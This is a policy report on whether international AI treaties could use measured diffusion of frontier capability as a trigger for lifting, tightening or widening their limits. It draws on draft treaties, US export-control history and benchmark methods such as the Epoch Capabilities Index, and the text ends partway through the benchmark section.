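# Measuring the international spread of frontier AI capability as a treaty trigger

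## What a diffusion trigger is and what it would do

A diffusion trigger is a treaty provision that takes effect when a stated measure of diffusion passes a stated threshold. Diffusion here means the spread of a capability from the state or firm that first had it to others. Proposed international agreements to restrict the most advanced artificial intelligence could use such a trigger to loosen, tighten or end their limits once other countries can build what only one or two could build when the parties signed.

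Researchers describe AI capability relative to the frontier, the highest level any developer has reached by a given date. A frontier model is one at or near that level. The public frontier counts only released models, since developers may keep stronger ones to themselves. What a model does depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers. Training is the automated process that adjusts these numbers using a large body of data. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Evaluators compare finished models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems.

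Many developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, producing open-weight models that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The developer cannot recall the copies. The leader is the state with the most capable models, and a follower is any state behind it.

### Limits that a trigger could act on

No treaty yet caps frontier AI, but researchers have drafted some, and a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has written out the articles of one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Artificial superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter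 than humans at all cognitive tasks.

Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand, give officials access to the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The ban starts at 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement.

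Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, so the ban would cover training runs smaller than those developers had already completed. Scher and colleagues would rather cap capability, but they cap compute because inspectors can count it and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

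Scher and colleagues don't fix the conditions for ending these limits, but they suggest some: a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) with years of success behind it, a settled consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. In the version they presented at a conference in 2026, they also cite a public statement asking for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". None of these is a diffusion condition. The one on proliferation is even the reverse, since limits would ease once states had brought the spread of AI under control.

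The articles have no diffusion condition either. The agreement has no end date. A technical body may revise the FLOP thresholds, but either the US or China can veto a revision, and a conference reviews the whole agreement every three years. A party may leave on twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

### Whether any AI treaty contains one

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book that argues for a worldwide halt. It has the same FLOP limits but shares power more widely, with a fifteen-member council that could change the thresholds by majority vote. Its provisions on revision, duration and withdrawal do not depend on how many countries have caught up.

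Other proposals differ mostly in where they set the compute threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed those published since 2023 and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Several of the proposals allow for regular revision, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute a model needs. One would forbid the riskiest development until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Scholefield and colleagues also propose a "conditional" treaty, under which national AI safety institutes would audit large models and governments would pause development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. The only binding treaty on their list of existing initiatives, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no ceiling on training that a trigger could lift.

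*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is the most direct study of how an AI agreement might end. It sorts the possible conditions for relaxing an agreement into seven types. An agreement might have no such condition, expire on a fixed date, let parties withdraw after extraordinary events, wait for progress in preparedness, leave the condition for a new body to write, require a period without AI-related incidents, or require a single global development project. Diffusion is not one of the seven. Finke also reviews the main arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), START, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and finds none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

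No clause in either draft text, in any of Finke's seven types or in any proposal as Scholefield and colleagues describe it takes legal effect when a measure of spread crosses a threshold. However, both drafts leave much detail to unwritten annexes, which could contain such a trigger.

What the literature does have is a cousin of the trigger, in the law of withdrawal. The case Finke treats as typical is a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and starts building the facilities. The parties would want to leave in time to stay ahead. Since the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, Finke recommends four months' notice, a third of what the MIRI draft requires. Finke also thinks that such a newcomer is a likely ground for invoking Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which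 lets a party out after a fundamental change of circumstances. But under both routes each government judges the spread for itself, with no agreed measure and no agreed number. Article 62 also covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, so a treaty that mentions diffusion at all probably closes that door and had better supply another. (The nearest working precedents are in US export law, which has long asked whether buyers can get a technology abroad.)

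### Lifting, tightening and admitting

A drafter could attach very different consequences to the same measurement. The most obvious is to lift a limit that is no longer effective. If several countries outside the agreement already train models at 10^25 FLOP, a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP restrains only the states that signed.

A trigger could also tighten the limits because a dangerous capability is getting into more hands. The MIRI draft includes a procedure for tightening limits but no measure of spread. Its director-general may change the FLOP thresholds at once when inaction would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the US and China both agree to keep it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute required for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22, the level below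 which nobody needs permission, in a little over four years. They respond by restricting research into better algorithms. A treaty without such restrictions would have to keep lowering its thresholds, and evidence of spread could determine how quickly.

The trigger could instead change who sits on the governing council. In the MIRI draft the council starts with two members, and Scher and colleagues expect that it may admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. Admission is discretionary in the draft, but a diffusion trigger could make it a rule that a state that demonstrably reaches a given level gets a seat, along with the duty to declare its data centres and receive inspectors.

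A report that a fifth country has reached last year's frontier could be a reason to relax the treaty, strengthen it or enlarge its council, depending on what the parties wanted the treaty for. If the trigger clause doesn't specify the response in advance, the parties will argue about it after the event and do little else.

### Should spread lift the limits?

The case for lifting the restrictions starts from their drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and risk exposing sensitive information to foreign inspectors. They accept these drawbacks for the sake of safety. If a country outside the agreement reaches the forbidden level anyway, the states that kept their word still bear the drawbacks but no longer get the safety.

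Fairness is another reason to give the agreement a known exit. Under the MIRI draft, two governments hold vetoes, states outside the agreement can hardly buy AI chips, and a state that withdraws must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Without an end date, these inequalities are permanent. The NPT has a similar lasting division. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967, and India and Pakistan, which demonstrated weapons later, have never joined. A government that expects to become capable has little reason to sign a treaty that will permanently treat it as incapable. Finke also argues that the less sovereignty an agreement leaves its members, the more likely they are to break it. Members might stay longer if the agreement had a known exit.

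A capability does not become safe by spreading to more states. If ten states can build a system that might escape human control, an escape might happen in any of them. Finke holds that a good condition for relaxing an agreement should show whether the risks have been dealt with since the agreement began, and a count of capable states does not show that.

Lifting the cap once capability has spread also rewards leakage. A company that wants the cap gone could publish its model weights, and a government could be lenient with chip smugglers. Finke expects firms with money at stake to work towards satisfying any condition for relaxing the cap, whatever the intent behind it. That work might at least produce some safety research if the condition concerned safety, but under a diffusion condition it would directly spread the capability that the treaty exists to contain.

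Whether the spread of a capability makes a limit futile depends on the limit's purpose. A defender of lifting the limit can reply that the clause is justified because a futile limit protects nobody, not because lifting it is safe. That holds for bans on exporting chips or sharing weights, which exist to keep a capability away from others and have failed once others have it. A ceiling on training is meant to stop everybody, including the leader, from going beyond what exists. Followers who reach the present level do not defeat that ceiling unless they are outside the treaty and can go higher.

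This matters for the choice of measure because a ceiling produces parity by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. If both countries stopped at a common ceiling, the one behind would eventually reach it too. Their compliance would then trigger any clause that ended the treaty at parity between its own members.

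The futility argument works better when the remedy is narrow, and the MIRI draft already makes one narrow concession to it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were public. Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody can stop people from using those models, so their draft restricts only large further training of them.

To deal with leakage, a treaty can exclude spread that a party caused by its own breach. Similarly, under the Vienna Convention, a state may not invoke a fundamental change of circumstances that its own breach caused. The rule is sound, but applying it requires someone to establish whether a capability spread through theft, secret sharing or independent work, which is hard. Drafters could also require progress on safety, not just diffusion, before any limit is lifted. That would answer the safety objection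 but weaken much of the original case for the trigger, because a limit that diffusion had made useless would stay in force until the safety research succeeded.

Opponents of lifting must also decide what to do when a country outside the treaty catches up. The MIRI draft's answer starts with sanctions and escalates through cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Anyone who rejects a diffusion exit but is unwilling to go that far needs a third option, and the obvious one is to admit the newcomer to the council. Scher and colleagues themselves foresee leaders having to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of nullifying the agreement.

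All this seems to support a response short of ending the treaty. Spread beyond the treaty's reach is a good reason to reopen a limit and drop the specific controls it has made ineffective, but it gives little reason to think the danger has passed.

### The parts of a trigger

A working clause has to settle six things. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
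|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The quantity to measure | Number of states outside the treaty in which a developer has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP |
| Data source | Who supplies the figures, and from what evidence | The treaty's technical body, from chip sales, satellite images and company reports |
| Threshold | How much spread is enough | Three states |
| Persistence | How long the reading must hold | Two half-yearly reports in a row |
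| Determination | Which body formally finds that the condition has come true | The governing council, within 60 days of the second report |
| Legal effect | What changes | The ban on training moves from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP |

A threshold can be fixed at an absolute level, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the example, or move with the current frontier. A moving threshold might be a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, or a benchmark score within a few points of the leading model's.

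Fixed thresholds become outdated. As chips get cheaper, more states will eventually pass any given level, even while the leader pulls further ahead, so the trigger may end up measuring the spread of something obsolete. The same amount of compute also achieves more over time. At the estimated threefold yearly improvement, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would do what a run of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP does today.

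A moving threshold keeps up with the field, but it can remain unmet even after a dozen states acquire an ability that the parties found alarming when they signed, because the leader has advanced further. It also gives the leader some influence over whether the trigger is met. Once a treaty halts the frontier, the threshold stops moving too, which brings back the problem of other states catching up because the leader is complying with the treaty.

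The choice between a fixed and a moving threshold should depend on what the parties fear. Help with building a biological weapon becomes dangerous at a certain level of skill, regardless of who ranks first, so a clause that tightens controls for that reason should use a fixed threshold. If the parties mainly fear being overtaken while they hold back, a moving threshold fits better, because that risk depends on their position relative to outsiders.

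### Four tests for a measure

The four most obvious candidates for the indicator are parity on benchmarks, the performance of open-weight models, the cost of reproducing a capability, and the number of states able to train models at a given scale. The same questions apply to each.

- Does it track the capability that matters? A number can rise for years without the dangerous ability spreading at all, or the reverse.
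- Is it robust? It should keep its meaning as training methods change, and when states or companies have a reason to push it up or down.
- Can outsiders observe it? A figure that only the measured state can supply is worth as much as that state's word.
- Is it hard to dispute? Two governments that dislike each other, looking at the same evidence, should arrive at the same reading.

Finke grades whole conditions on accuracy, verifiability, preservation of sovereignty and precedent. The last two concern the treaty clause more than the number inside it. Accuracy and verifiability cover much the same ground as the four questions, but each combines more than one requirement. Accuracy includes resistance to gaming, and verifiability includes both a clear definition and evidence that every party trusts. It helps to separate these because a measure can meet one requirement and fail another. For example,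 anyone can look up a released model's benchmark score, but experts can still disagree about what it means. An intelligence agency's estimate of a rival's data centres may be correct even though no third country can check it.

None of Finke's seven types gets a high grade for both accuracy and verifiability. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but is a poor guide to risk, while progress in preparedness is the most accurate but harder to verify. Finke ranks accuracy first, sovereignty second and verifiability third. That order is doubtful for a clause triggered by a measurement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal. If governments can disagree for that long about whether a state has left a treaty, they can also disagree about whether one model is as good as another.

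Measuring diffusion is easier in one respect than capping training. Scher and colleagues settled for compute as their measure because nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do. Diffusion concerns models that already exist, which evaluators can test directly if they can get access. But they may not know that a model exists if the company or ministry that holds it has never released it.

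## How US export law has tested whether a technology is available abroad

Since 1977, US law has directed presidents not to control exports of goods that buyers can get from other countries, unless national security requires the control. Officials call the existence of these other sources "foreign availability". The rule ties a legal consequence to a finding about how far a technology has spread, much as a diffusion trigger would.

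The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, applies the test as part of licensing exports of civilian goods with military uses. One government therefore writes the criteria, collects the evidence and decides the outcome, which affects only its own rules. Parties to an AI treaty would have to agree on all of this with rivals, so a treaty body should probably expect at least as much trouble as American officials have had with each other.

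### The procedure in Part 768

Part 768 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, contains the rules. Foreign availability legally exists once the Secretary of Commerce finds that four criteria are met. Part 768 does not mention AI, so the last column is only a guess at how each criterion would apply to a model.

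| Criterion | What the Secretary must find | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Its developers have trained such a model, or people there can download one |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | A foreign developer trained it, though perhaps on American chips |
| Sufficient quantity | Supply is large enough to defeat the control; for a rival state, enough for its military needs | One copy of the weights is enough, so any shortage would be in chips to run it |
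| Comparable quality | The foreign item is alike in function, technological approach, performance, maintenance and service life, and in anything else relevant to the control's purpose | Similar scores on whichever tests matter for that purpose |

The last two criteria depend on what the control is for. Even large sales of foreign machine tools don't make a control on better tools pointless if the foreign ones are too imprecise for weapons work. This is sensible, but officials who disagree about a control's purpose will also disagree about whether foreign supply has made it ineffective. The quantity test also requires an estimate of a rival's military needs, which the rival has no reason to provide.

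Under the first criterion, BIS ordinarily ignores goods that a friendly country could get only under licence from a government that controls them in cooperation with the United States. Licensed trade among the cooperating countries does not show that their controls have failed. Treaty drafters could copy this exclusion so that parity between members would not end the treaty.

An assessment of foreign availability can start in four ways. Any company or trade association may file a claim asking BIS to lift a control. A company that BIS has refused a licence has 90 days to argue that the refusal is pointless because the buyer can get the item elsewhere. If the company wins, BIS approves only the items, countries and quantities in that application. Technical Advisory Committees, which advise the government on export controls, can certify that a rival state has access to an item. The Secretary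 can also begin an assessment unprompted.

BIS accepts ordinary commercial evidence, such as catalogues, sales receipts, shipping documents, photographs, trade-press articles and eyewitness accounts. To judge quality, it accepts a sample of the foreign product, a comparison by an independent laboratory, or proof that both products meet the same published standard. BIS usually needs several kinds of evidence for each criterion. It sets no numerical standard of proof, but evidence has to be "credible", or for some purposes "credible and dependable".

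A company that files a claim should get the Secretary's determination within four months and a published notice within five. The Secretary answers a committee's certification within 90 days, but an assessment that the Secretary starts has no deadline. These periods begin only when BIS decides it has enough evidence to open an assessment, so officials who want more time can ask for more evidence.

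A finding that an item is available abroad normally ends the licence requirement, but the President can keep it by deciding that lifting it would harm national security. Nobody can appeal this decision, called a National Security Override. It lasts six months, during which the government must negotiate with the supplying country to cut off the supply. The President can add up to twelve months by certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. If the item is still available when the talks end, BIS must lift the requirement. A treaty could give its members the same kind of override, allowing a government to act on fears it can't prove but requiring it to try to fix the problem and to drop the override if the problem remains.

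Part 768 has large gaps. It applies only to national security controls, so a foreign policy control can stay in place even after a finding that it is ineffective. It also excludes encryption products that were moved from the munitions list in 1996, software that people can copy about as easily as model weights.

The text is also out of date. In June 2026 its list of "controlled countries" still included Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Romania, all now NATO members. It also still allowed four months for a review by COCOM, the Western allies' export-control committee, which dissolved in 1994. The programme remains open to claims, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments*. A treaty that lists the states whose progress counts would need someone to keep the list current.

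### How it worked in the 1980s

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how Commerce used the procedure in the 1980s. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988) covers the 35 assessments that Commerce had begun by July 1987.

| Outcome by July 1987 | Cases | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce lifted the control because of foreign availability | 2 | Automatic wafer saws, infrared detectors |
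| Commerce decided that existing rules required no licence | 3 | Floppy disks, two kinds of spectrometer |
| Commerce found no foreign availability and kept the control | 4 | Chipmaking alignment systems, Winchester disk drives, aerial film, office switching systems |
| Unfinished | 26 | |

The nine finished cases took 16 months on average, with a median of 12 and a range from 6 to 28. The expected time under the law and Commerce's own regulations was 90 days. One unfinished case had been open for 47 months. Commerce sped up afterwards, and by early January 1988 it had published positive findings or lifted controls on four more products, including a ship's propeller and a weedkiller.

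Commerce replied that the statute set the 90-day limit only for claims certified by a Technical Advisory Committee. It also disputed GAO's count of cases, though both had access to the same files. By its own records, Commerce had begun 84 assessments and completed 67 by October 1987. It included internal studies and counted cases as closed even without a published finding, whereas GAO counted a case as complete only once the determination had appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

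Gathering evidence and writing a first draft was the slowest stage, taking a median of seven months and a maximum of 28. The best evidence would have been a foreign manufacturer's component costs and sales, or the Soviet bloc's military requirements, but only the manufacturers and the Soviet buyers had this information, and neither was likely to share it with the US government. Commerce's office of 19 staff relied on brochures, trade fairs, industry contacts and intelligence reports. Analysts mostly assumed that a product was not of American origin unless they found clear evidence of controlled American parts. GAO thought this evidence was probably the best that Commerce could realistically get, but wanted the regulations to state openly what Commerce would accept.

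Much of the remaining delay came from the Defense Department. Commerce had to consult Defense but did not need its agreement. GAO nevertheless found Commerce reluctant to publish findings when Defense objected, which Commerce denied. Defense often disputed findings that a product was available abroad. Commerce officials said it had never opposed a finding that a product was unavailable. In ten cases, Commerce had drafted a finding that the product was available and received Defense's response but had not completed the case. One case had been waiting more than three years since that response, and two others more than two years.

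Commerce and Defense could not agree on how to share documents. Commerce offered to let Defense read the files at Commerce's offices, but Defense said it lacked the staff and wanted photocopies. Defense did not share its own evidence with Commerce either. GAO examined Defense's evidence in two disputed cases and found it "generally inconclusive" because it came mostly from the knowledge of engineers and consultants.

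Defense asked the President to override Commerce in four cases, and the decision took four months. The President declined in three, which concerned jig grinders (precision machine tools), wire bonders (used in assembling chips) and 16-bit microcomputers. The National Security Advisor told Commerce in June 1987 to begin lifting the controls. Commerce did not publish its finding on wire bonders until September, or the one on jig grinders until December. COCOM lifted its controls on the microcomputers in October as part of a wider review. When GAO finished its report, manufacturers were already selling 32-bit machines, but Commerce still had not published a finding on the 16-bit ones because lawyers and Defense officials were working on the wording.

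A procedure this slow would be nearly useless for frontier AI. Finke, like Scher and colleagues, puts the American lead over China at roughly six or seven months. The average case in GAO's sample took more than twice that long, and even the four months that Part 768 now allows would use up more than half of the lead. Analysts can now download an open-weight model and test it the same day, which was not possible when the evidence was a Soviet purchasing record. This removes much of the delay in gathering evidence about published models, but it doesn't help with secret models or with officials who dislike the findings.

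Congress was considering a remedy for that last problem when GAO reported. A House bill would have given Commerce 180 days to decide a licence applicant's claim, and a Senate bill would have given it 120. Under either bill, the exporter would no longer need a licence if Commerce published nothing by the deadline. The Defense Department worried that this could release strategic goods from control without proper analysis. The objection is serious, and it would be stronger for a treaty that lifted a limit on dangerous AI when officials missed a deadline. Having a missed deadline trigger a meeting or a vote instead would put pressure on slow officials with less risk.

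### Raising the limits on computers

For computers, officials set a performance limit above which an exporter needed a licence, and raised it as fast machines became common. They mostly avoided judging case by case whether a computer was available abroad. From the early 1990s they measured composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula combined the speed, word length and number of a machine's processors, so an official could calculate the figure from a specification sheet without running a program.

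The most contested limit applied to Tier 3, a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. At first the limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
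| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose about 27-fold in a little over six years. Officials left it unchanged for almost four years, then raised it five times in thirty months. Congress had slowed them down with a 1997 law that required the President to report any increase in the level for notifying Tier 3 exports and then wait 180 days. Because computer speeds were doubling every couple of years, a new limit was already partly out of date when it took effect after that wait. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

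The 1995 limits drew on a study that Commerce and Defense commissioned from Stanford University. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart asked which computers governments could still realistically keep from a determined buyer. Their answer was a "lower bound of controllability", the performance level below which export controls no longer work. Small, cheap machines that were sold in large numbers through dealers and needed little support from their makers were hard to control, while large machines with a few known owners and a resident engineer were easy to control.

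Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach about 7,000 by 1997. They also looked for military and scientific work that needed more computing power than the lower bound, since a control made sense only if such work existed. A limit below the bound would burden sellers without stopping anybody, and a limit above all the important work would protect nothing. In 1998, Goodman and Wolcott, writing with Patrick Homer, stressed a problem that had grown since 1995. Buyers could order a modest machine and add processors later, so its performance at shipment understated what they could attain.

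Foreign availability under Part 768 requires a "non-US source", whereas the lower bound depends on whether anyone can still keep a machine from spreading, regardless of where it came from. Most of the machines that Goodman and colleagues judged uncontrollable were American or contained American processors, so they would have had difficulty meeting the Part 768 test. An AI treaty concerned with futile limits should probably disregard origin too, because an American open-weight model is as easy to download in Beijing as a French one.

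The estimate depended heavily on judgment. In 1998, GAO reviewed the 1995 decision and found that the Stanford study lacked empirical evidence for its conclusion that such machines were uncontrollable. GAO also noted that the study had not assessed how countries of concern could use the machines for military purposes, although its commission required it to. A bound based on sales figures, prices and expert opinion was useful for policy, but a government that opposed the result could have challenged it on many points.

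By the early 2000s the metric was failing. Engineers were building powerful systems by linking large numbers of ordinary processors, and the metric did not distinguish these well from specialised supercomputers. Individual mass-market chips were also approaching the limits. In 2006 the US adopted adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops. It counts only floating-point arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which scientific simulation needs. It also gives vector processors, which are typical of specialised supercomputers, three times the weight of ordinary ones. The new limit for computers was 0.75 weighted teraflops. By January 2025 the control-list entry for software and know-how to develop digital computers started at 24 weighted teraflops.

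Much of the arithmetic in AI training uses shorter numbers, which adjusted peak performance does not count. BIS therefore controls AI chips with a third metric, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Officials have needed three ways of measuring computer performance in about thirty years, and each change followed a shift in how engineers built or used the machines. Treaty parties can raise a threshold fairly easily if they have agreed on a procedure, but changing what it measures means renegotiating the whole agreement. Parties to a treaty that relies on any single measure of AI should expect to make such a change sooner than officials did with the computer controls.

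### A threshold tied to open-weight models

In January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (90 Fed. Reg. 4544), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It restricted chips worldwide and created the first US export control on model weights. Part of its limit would adjust automatically.

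The control applied to closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, trained with 10^26 or more operations. Anyone sending such weights abroad would need a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. The main exception was for companies based in the US and eighteen allied places, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, if they met security conditions. The control also covered weights that foreign developers had produced with American chip technology. It did not restrict access to a model over the internet.

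BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations partly because of foreign availability. Weights of models below that level were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable models, so BIS thought controlling them would be ineffective. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier. It used the number of operations as a proxy for capability and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

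The rule includes a method for counting operations. Take a simple network with *N* parameters. Passing one item of training data through it requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2*N* operations. Working backwards to adjust the parameters takes another 4*N*. Training on *D* items therefore takes

*C* = 6*ND*.

A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion items of data, which are words or pieces of words for a language model. Developers also had to count further training after the main run. If more than a tenth of the operations involved unpublished data generated by a single other model, developers had to include the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also secret, they had to include the operations used to train it.

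The part that resembles a diffusion trigger is Note 2 to the new list entry, 4E091, on page 4579. It exempts any model "trained utilizing fewer 'operations' than the number needed" to match the most advanced published model. Three phrases specify that number:

- The match is in capability, "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
- The estimate of the operations is "based on the most efficient 'published' methods", so waste in the original training run doesn't raise it.
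- Once set, the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements".

In symbols, let *C*\* be the highest value so far of the compute that public methods would need to match the best open-weight model. The working threshold is then

*T* = max(10^26, *C*\*).

If a developer publishes a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, and companies can export closed models trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence. If somebody then publishes a method for matching that model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold stays at 3 × 10^26. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explained that the scale could "float upwards" with published models. The threshold would follow the capability of open-weight models instead of the frontier, and anyone in the world could raise it by publishing a strong enough model.

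BIS reasoned that nobody has a motive to steal a closed model when a better one is free to download. So in its explanation of the rule, BIS promised to exempt closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. However, Note 2 compares operations rather than the models themselves.

The difference is large when training is efficient. DeepSeek's V3, one of the strongest open-weight models when the rule appeared, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Public methods would presumably need about as many to match it, so *C*\* would be about thirty times too small to move the threshold. An American company would still need a licence for an inefficiently trained closed model that was weaker than V3 but took more than 10^26 operations to train. Open-weight models could match the frontier without moving the threshold if they were trained with little enough compute.

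A compute threshold can also be too permissive. If *C*\* rose to 3 × 10^26 operations, a company with better secret methods could use 2.9 × 10^26 to train a model far ahead of anything published, and export it freely. BIS acknowledged in the same document that closed developers had such methods. A trigger based on capability should compare capabilities directly, even though compute is easier to measure.

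BIS also did not specify in Note 2 which benchmarks to use, how to weight them or how close two scores must be to count as a match. An aggregate score can hide the skill that matters most. A closed model might rank below the best open-weight model overall but still be better at designing pathogens, which would give a thief a strong reason to steal it.

An exporter could classify its own model without an official first determining that the threshold had moved. It could rely on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if they had published any, or it could ask BIS for a ruling. ArentFox Schiff suggested that exporters might find it hard to compare a closed model with an open one in this way. Self-classification avoids the delays that GAO found in the 1980s, but it works only because BIS can punish an exporter that gets the answer wrong.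 A treaty has no equivalent power over a state that classifies its models in its own favor. The named institutions can also change. Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute less than five months after BIS gave it this job.

The explanation and the legal text also differ on how much training companies could add to an open-weight model without bringing it under the control. BIS's explanation gives the limit as 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the Note 2 figure, whichever is higher, while the list entry gives 2.5 × 10^25 or 25 per cent. BIS probably meant 2.5 × 10^25, since it is exactly a quarter of 10^26. Lawyers would follow the list entry, but between hostile governments an error like this could prolong a dispute for months.

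An exporter that disagreed could not have used the older test in Part 768, which covers only controls classed under national security. BIS classed the control on weights under regional stability and anti-terrorism, although it had justified the rule at length on national security grounds.

### What became of the rule

Exporters never had to comply with the control on weights, because the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the whole rule days before compliance was due to start on 15 May 2025. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hold back American innovation, in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It promised a simpler rule. BIS objected to the burden of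 the whole system, so the rescission is not evidence for or against a floating threshold.

Commerce did not follow its announcement with a formal repeal of the framework. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. GAO decided in 2026 that Commerce had only begun to rescind the framework, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that Commerce's instruction not to enforce the framework did count as a rule under the Act.

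BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, as part of a project to rescind portions of the framework, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) noted that by mid-year BIS had neither repealed the framework nor enforced it. The 10^26 threshold, with its link to open-weight models, remained in the published law, and a foreign government that read only that law would have thought the threshold was in force.

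## Comparing countries' best models on benchmarks

Benchmark parity means that a follower country's best model scores as well as the leader's, or within an agreed margin of it. A treaty that used parity as a trigger would have to specify which benchmarks to use and how close the scores must be. BIS left exporters to work out both when it tied its export threshold to the best open-weight model.

The treaty body would choose a set of benchmarks and fix the test conditions, such as which tools and how much computing power a model may use on each task. It would then run each country's best model, combine the results and check whether the gap between countries was smaller than the margin. If developers keep their best models secret, the body can compare only the best public ones.

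Benchmark comparisons are attractive mainly because they measure capability itself, not the money or chips that went into it. They are also quick, since an evaluator can test a released model in days. The hard parts are choosing the tests and knowing how large a gap in scores is meaningful.

### Combining many benchmarks into one score

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A benchmark saturates when the best models all score close to the maximum, so that it no longer shows which is better. A treaty that named one test would probably still be in force after that test had stopped being useful for comparing the best models.

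Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

*score* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

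*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability passes that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72 per cent on ARC-AGI and 59 per cent on WeirdML. A model's ECI has to rise by about 13 points for its ARC-AGI score to go from 20 to 80 per cent, and by about 35 points for the same increase on WeirdML. The benchmark with the steeper slope therefore separates similar models better, but over a narrower range of ECI.

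If the difficulty and slope are known, anyone can turn the formula round and infer capability from a score *s*:

*C* = *D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / α

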